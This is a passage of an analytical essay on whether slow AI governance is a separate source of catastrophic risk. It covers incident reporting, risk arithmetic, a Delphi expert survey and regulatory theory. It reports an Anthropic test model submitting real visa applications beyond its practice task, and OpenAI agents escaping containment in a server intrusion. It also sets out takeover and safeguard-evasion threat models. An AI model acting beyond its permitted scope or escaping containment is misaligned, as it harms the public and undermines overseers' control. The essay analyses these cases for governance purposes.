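On 4 October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Four days later Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but switched to the real one when the practice copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

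The task force responded by telling AI companies to report such incidents immediately and repair the harm. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force described reporting as an obligation but named no penalty for failing to report, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. On 17 October Clayton still described mandatory reporting as under consideration. An instruction without a legal basis or a penalty doesn't end rule lag, although companies that depend on the government's goodwill may well obey it.

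Other federal measures were also voluntary or preparatory. In mid-October three agencies, among them the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, and Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists guidance on prosecutions among the task force's jobs. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a brief item on a software vendor's site, says that the Super Intelligence Force also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents. If that is right, the idea has a precedent in the 1998 law that protected companies' good-faith statements about the year 2000 computer problem. GovAI favours a trial of similar protection, which could lead companies to report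 incidents they would otherwise hide, provided that it doesn't also excuse the negligence those reports reveal.

Australia made broader commitments. After an urgent review, the government accepted all 18 recommendations and promised a new AI safety regulator. But many of the recommendations only commit it to consider measures, including compulsory incident reports within a set time, independent assessments of models, and a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Enacting these measures would close the gap that left Services Australia uninformed.

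By early December none of these governments had put a new binding duty into force in response to the summer's incidents. The rule lag was almost four months and still growing, measured from the California hearing on 10 August, when officials acknowledged that their law did not cover the intrusion. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make its recommendations. The deadline for the accord's committee to meet is one day earlier.

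## Is governance lag a separate source of catastrophic risk?

In the argument over the Hugging Face intrusion, one side blames OpenAI's models and weak containment, and the other blames the lack of legal duties. Researchers who study catastrophes disagree more generally about the role of slow institutions. Some treat them as a danger in their own right, while others think delay only worsens dangers that start elsewhere. A third group, worried mainly about advanced AI, puts the technical danger first because even a prompt regulator could not stop a fast enough failure.

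### Three positions

*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), by the legal scholars Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, comes closest to a theory of delay as a source of risk. It follows a common practice in disaster research and divides risk into a hazard, such as a flood, the vulnerability of whatever it hits, and exposure to it. Liu, Lauta and Maas argue that researchers on human extinction look mostly for hazards big enough to kill everyone and neglect vulnerability and exposure. A society that leaves its weaknesses alone for long enough might collapse after a run of ordinary shocks, none of which would be alarming by itself. The paper does not estimate how likely such a collapse is, and in its scenario neglect leads to collapse only when shocks also occur.

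Some lists of AI risks also treat bad governance as a risk of its own. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks named in earlier frameworks into categories. One category, governance failure, covers regulation and oversight "that fail to keep pace with AI development", which nearly defines governance lag. It is grouped with inequality and environmental harm. But a polluted river or a lost job hurts people directly, whereas weak regulation hurts them only by letting some other harm happen. Its place on the list shows that many writers worry about governance, but not that governance failure is a separate cause.

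The multiplier view fits the scheme in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin et al., 2018), which describes each catastrophe by the critical systems it hits, the way the harm spreads across the world, and the failure of people and institutions to prevent or limit it. In the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, for instance, the systems were Windows computers, the harm spread through an update channel, and the failure was that nobody had required a staged release. Governance lag belongs with the failures of prevention, so it can be part of any catastrophe without starting one. The scheme also gives some support to the view that lag is a source of risk, because if every catastrophe requires a failure of prevention, better prevention could in principle stop them all.

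The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the main argument for putting technical risk first in *Superintelligence* (2014). In what he called a fast takeoff, an AI system would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within minutes, hours or days, and people might notice nothing until they had lost control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, added in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, but the first serious failure of a system much smarter than people might kill everyone. In either case, a regulator who acted on the first day of evidence would be too late.

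Fast failures defeat oversight that waits for them to begin, but safeguards installed beforehand can still work. In 2010 the E-mini market fell too fast for officials to respond, but an automatic pause that the exchange had already installed stopped the fall. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that nobody may be able to design such a safeguard in advance if the system can look for ways round it. The Hugging Face intrusion partly supports him, since OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. But the agents also left visible signs for weeks, and OpenAI could still switch them off.

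Yudkowsky still sees a role for governance, and in 2023 he called for an international halt to the largest training runs. If he is right, a useful rule has to take effect before anyone builds the dangerous system, and so before the recognition lag starts. People who put technical risk first may therefore need faster lawmaking than anyone else.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is an abrupt event, such as the takeover by a superintelligent system that Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems and lost trust, until a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse. Accumulative risk lies between the source and multiplier views, because AI systems cause the smaller harms but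 slow institutions let them build up.

The strongest challenge to the multiplier view comes from Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states and firms have served people's interests partly because they needed people's labour, spending and consent. AI that replaced people in all these roles could weaken that protection even if every system worked as its owner wished, leaving no technical fault for lag to multiply. But replacing people would itself be a hazard, and slow institutions would only fail to respond to it. I would count lag as a source in the strict sense only if it could cause a catastrophe without any hazard, and none of these writers describes such a case.

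### Why lag has no fixed share of the risk

A simple calculation shows why the argument about shares has no answer. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of a serious fault each year, a fault has a 20% chance of turning into a cascade, and a cascade has a 5% chance of doing damage from which nobody can recover. The yearly chance of catastrophe is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Suppose better engineering can halve the chance of a fault, and better oversight can halve both the chance of a cascade and the chance of no recovery.

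| Change | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | None |
| Half as many faults | 0.05% | 50% |
| Cascades and failed recoveries both half as likely | 0.025% | 75% |
| All three halved | 0.0125% | 87.5% |

Engineering alone removes half the risk and oversight alone removes three quarters. These shares add up to 125% because each catastrophe needs all three steps, so either party could have prevented some of the same disasters. If the engineers act first, they remove 50 percentage points and oversight removes another 37.5. If oversight comes first, it removes 75 points and the engineers remove only 12.5. There is no set order, so no fixed share of the risk can be attributed to governance lag.

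The same puzzle arises in phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which a substance in ordinary food damages a child's brain. A special diet prevents most of the damage. Both the gene and the food are necessary for the harm, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of it is genetic.

Oversight seems to do better in the table only because the example gives it two of the three steps. If the fault is split into the chance that a programmer writes a bug and the chance that the bug reaches a live system, engineers who halve both also remove three quarters of the risk. Real institutions also don't divide the work this neatly. A rule on trimming trees would have prevented faults in Ohio, and engineers design the relays that stop cascades.

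Technical risk comes first when a fault is certain to cascade and nobody can recover. The last two chances in the calculation are then both 100%, so the risk equals the chance of a fault and better crisis management achieves nothing. Bostrom's fast takeoff is a case of this kind, so his disagreement with the others is really about how close to 100% those two chances are, which they cannot settle from past accidents.

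To show the effect of lag, the calculation has to include time. Suppose the better oversight arrives as a rule that cuts the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.025%. Over twelve years, the total risk is about 1.2% if the rule takes effect only at the end, and about 0.45% if it takes effect after two years. The ten extra years of lag add 0.75 percentage points. If there were no faults, they would add nothing, as the multiplier view implies.

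### When hazards pile up

The best argument that governance lag is a separate source of catastrophic risk is that a longer lag leaves more hazards open at once. Suppose companies create three serious new hazards a year and each stays open for six years, until somebody enforces a rule against it. On average, 3 × 6 = 18 hazards are then open at any time. With a lag of two years, there would be six. If each open hazard carries its own 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, the total yearly chance falls from about 1.8% to 0.6%, in proportion to the lag.

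Hazards can also combine, as the silent alarms and the overgrown trees did in Ohio. Eighteen open hazards make 153 possible pairs and six make 15, so if catastrophes come from pairs, cutting the lag to a third cuts the risk to about a tenth. Accumulative risks seem different to me because the lag determines how many weaknesses exist at once.

 It still multiplies hazards that somebody else creates.

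Institutions could also fall behind permanently. If they can deal with only two hazards a year while companies create three, the backlog grows by one every year, and each new hazard waits longer than the last. This is a precise version of the pacing problem. No one knows whether any government is in this position, because nobody has counted hazards this way.

### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the Delphi study that supplied the lower threshold for a catastrophe, is the largest attempt so far to quantify governance failure and competing sources of risk. The researchers surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round. After each round, the experts saw the combined answers and the anonymous reasons for them, and could revise their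 own.

The panel used the repository's 24 categories, and experts rated only those in which they claimed expertise. For governance failure, 155 did, the second-highest number for any category. Each expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming that both would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

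The top level, catastrophic harm, included harms that can't be counted, such as a global collapse of democracy, as well as the deaths and damage in the lower threshold. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, experts had to use the highest level that any of ten kinds of harm reached. A world without privacy would therefore count as a catastrophe even if nobody died, so the panel's percentages overstate the chance of passing either the death figure or the damage figure.

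| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if nothing changes | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | About 14% | Between 5% and 10% |

Both figures for governance failure are inferences. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 14 to 17% for governance failure and competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states). Competitive dynamics is at the top of that range, which leaves about 14% for governance failure. The range of 5 to 10% with pragmatic efforts comes from their statements that every risk stayed above 5% and that only five risks, not including governance failure, stayed above 10%.

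One panellist put the business-as-usual chance at 40%, almost three times the panel's mean, arguing that governance failure directly causes other harms, especially racing and unsafe deployment. That reasoning supports the multiplier view better than it supports treating governance failure as a separate category. If a race between companies ends in disaster because nobody regulated it, that disaster could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure and dangerous capabilities.

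Overlap makes the headline finding hard to use. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If 18 such risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85

If all 18 categories described the same event, its probability would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. Their account of the categories is also inconsistent. They write in the supplement that the categories were meant to be mutually exclusive, but in a footnote to the paper that the repository had put each risk under its most relevant heading.

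The second scenario raises a further problem for estimating the risk from governance failure, because it assumes that governments make sensible efforts. That assumption removes part of the failure, so the panel had to estimate the harm from what remained. The difference between the scenarios is more informative for the five other risks in the table, where pragmatic efforts cut the estimates by roughly 40 to 60%. This is the panel's rough view of what timely action by companies and governments could achieve. More than half of the risk from dangerous capabilities remains even with these efforts, which partly supports people who put technical risk first. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the efforts short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

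The Delphi study's panel is a weakness. Experts on AI risk who volunteer for a survey on the subject are probably more worried than other experts, and 79% of those who gave a region came from Europe or North America. Only 12 worked for governments and nine for leading AI companies, so few had seen from the inside how either responds to a hazard. Specialists also tend to give higher odds of extreme events than forecasters with good records do. Earlier forecasting tournaments used a much higher threshold of 800 million deaths, and their estimates for AI by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The Delphi study gives no estimate for that threshold.

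Some panellists misread or disputed the scale. Comments on cyberattacks and scams gave the threshold for catastrophic damage as 20 billion dollars a year, when it was 100 billion. Another panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning 100,000 dollars each lost a year's pay, the loss would reach 100 billion and count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole was better off. The scale also had no level for losses between 10 and 100 billion.

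Others doubted that governance failure belonged on the list. The survey asked how vulnerable each group was to each risk, and one expert objected that regulators can't be vulnerable to governance failure, because that failure is regulators failing at their jobs. Another, commenting on fraud, compared regulators with judges, who are responsible for how they handle criminals but do not commit the crimes. Both objections are sound. A third panellist argued that AI developers are vulnerable, because every company's staff are endangered by other companies' recklessness.

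*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Repository's summary of its own project, concludes that AI needs binding rules and somebody to enforce them. That may well be right, but it goes beyond the data, because the researchers asked how large each risk was and who should deal with it, not which measures would work.

### Does the law really lag?

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, doubts that law simply trails behind technology. In work on legal change from 2007 onwards, she separated several problems that people lump together as lag. A new activity may need a law that doesn't exist. Lawyers may not know how an existing law applies, as when American officials feared in 1998 that a court might class swaps as futures. A rule may cover too much or too little. Australia's data-breach law bound the agency whose data an OpenAI agent reached but placed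 no duty on OpenAI. A rule may also have lost its purpose. Most new technologies cause none of these problems, because general laws on contract, fraud and negligence already cover them. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI, for example, relies on a ban on deceptive practices that dates from 1938.

Her objection counts against measuring lag by listing technologies without their own statute. It counts less against measuring lag from evidence of a hazard, because the hazard exists whichever law ought to cover it. Her account also explains some cases better than the pacing problem does. Congress legislated early for online platforms in 1996 and for derivatives in 2000, and both laws kept regulators or courts out, so acting faster would not have helped.

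Thierer, who equates the Collingridge dilemma with the pacing problem, defends waiting. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) he argued that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with harms as they appear, because rules written for the worst case also prevent benefits that nobody can foresee. His favourite example is the commercial internet, which American governments mostly left alone in the 1990s. The argument is strong where failures are small, separate and reversible, because a country can then learn from its mistakes without much harm. His exception for harms that are likely, immediate and irreversible is sensible but hard to apply in time. Credit default swaps did not look like an immediate threat in 2000, and Boeing's engineers regarded a faulty vane as survivable.

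### When slower adoption pays

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled this disagreement in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may be dangerous. Nobody knows at first whether it is, and each year without a disaster makes danger seem less likely. If a disaster comes, some of the industries that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later.

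A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one causes a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. After t quiet years, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to

e^(−0.1t) / (1 + e^(−0.1t))

An industry would gain $10 billion a year from adopting a technology but lose $300 billion in a disaster. If the technology has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year, the expected loss in the first year is 0.5 × 0.1 × 300 = $15 billion. This is more than the gain, so the industry should wait until the chance of danger falls to one third, which takes about seven years without a disaster. An industry with the same gain but only $150 billion to lose has an expected first-year loss of $7.5 billion and should adopt at once. The industries with the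 most to lose should therefore adopt last.

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that if the damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly. A disaster causes losses in every later year, and faster growth raises those losses by more than it raises the current year's gain. Without regulation, companies adopt too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. Applying the same tax or rule to every industry helps but is usually not enough, because industries differ in how much they stand to lose.

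Slowing a system's adoption can limit exposure as much as passing a rule sooner. In the earlier example, the number of dependants doubled every 18 months and the rule took six years, so exposure grew sixteenfold. If the number had doubled every three years, exposure would have grown only fourfold, the same as if the rule had taken three years at the original growth rate. A government that can't speed up its legislature may still be able to slow the spread of a system, for instance by keeping it out of hospitals until trials end.

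The model is less helpful to regulators of AI in two respects. Its basic version assumes that society learns as time passes, however few people use the technology. In practice people find many faults only through use, so they would learn little under a complete ban, which supports Thierer's position. Years without harm are also weak evidence of safety when developers keep replacing the product. A chatbot's harmless record in 2023 is little evidence about the safety of an agent that can break into servers in 2026, so the count of years without harm should restart with each large change in ability.

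### Rules that create hazards

A rule made promptly can itself do damage. China's stock market is a better example than Microsoft's complaint about its 2009 undertaking to the European Commission, since that undertaking did not stop Microsoft from moving security software out of the kernel. After a crash in the summer of 2015, Chinese regulators quickly designed a circuit breaker that took effect at the start of January 2016. A fall of 5% in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day.

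The breaker closed the market on 4 January, its first day in use, and again on 7 January after less than 15 minutes of trading. The two limits were so close together that when trading resumed after the first halt, investors rushed to sell before the second. The regulator suspended the scheme that night. A slower design process might have caught the mistake, because American exchanges had long used wider gaps. But the harm lasted only four days because the regulator could switch the rule off, and Collingridge recommended this kind of reversible decision.

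Hugo Roger Paz, of the National University of Tucumán in Argentina, thinks such failures are normal. In his 2025 white paper, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, he argues that AI laws that sort systems by level of risk assume that causes are simple and that companies respond passively. He says companies instead redesign products to fall into a lower category, or move the risky part to a supplier or another country, so compliance rises while the harm continues somewhere less visible. He concludes that better categories can't solve the problem, and that regulators should map how the whole system behaves, simulate a rule before adopting it, and revise it as they learn.

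Companies do behave like this. Strict rules for banks before 2008 helped push lending towards firms that regulators could barely monitor. But Paz's critique rests on the general properties of complex systems, not on measurements of displaced harm, and it would also predict that conventional regulation fails in aviation, a complex industry whose companies respond to incentives. Accident rates there fell for decades under conventional certification and inspection. Simulation is a sensible precaution, though a simulation of traders in China would have needed to include the rush to sell.

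*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) makes a more careful case, pointing out that a defect in one widely used model can reach every product built on it, and that new abilities can appear suddenly as developers enlarge their models. In effect, the paper describes the Collingridge dilemma. It draws a comparison with a pandemic, in which closing a border does the most good early, when the evidence is poorest. The case for strong action can therefore weaken as the evidence improves, although most officials expect it to strengthen.

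Kolt and colleagues want regulators to have the resources to act early and at scale, to adjust rules as conditions change, and to set thresholds for action that allow for rare, extreme events. They criticise the EU's AI Act for defining systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects, which leaves out unforeseeable ones. The criticism is accurate, but a company can't be expected to reduce an effect that nobody could foresee. A duty to limit damage from any cause, for example by releasing updates in stages, avoids this problem. Kolt and colleagues also note that laws with built-in procedures for change seldom specify what evidence should trigger a change. That gap is easier to fill, and filling it would directly shorten the rule lag.

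Complex systems don't always need complex rules. In a 2012 speech, *The Dog and the Frisbee*, Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England compared two measures of the strength of about 100 large banks before the financial crisis. A simple ratio of capital to total assets was better at predicting which banks would fail than the official measure, which weighted each asset by its estimated risk. Detailed weights depend on past data and give banks thousands of details to exploit. But the simple ratio requires the same capital for a risky loan as for a safe one, which encourages risky lending. The international rules that followed the crisis use both measures, so a bank that exploits a weakness in one still has to satisfy the other.
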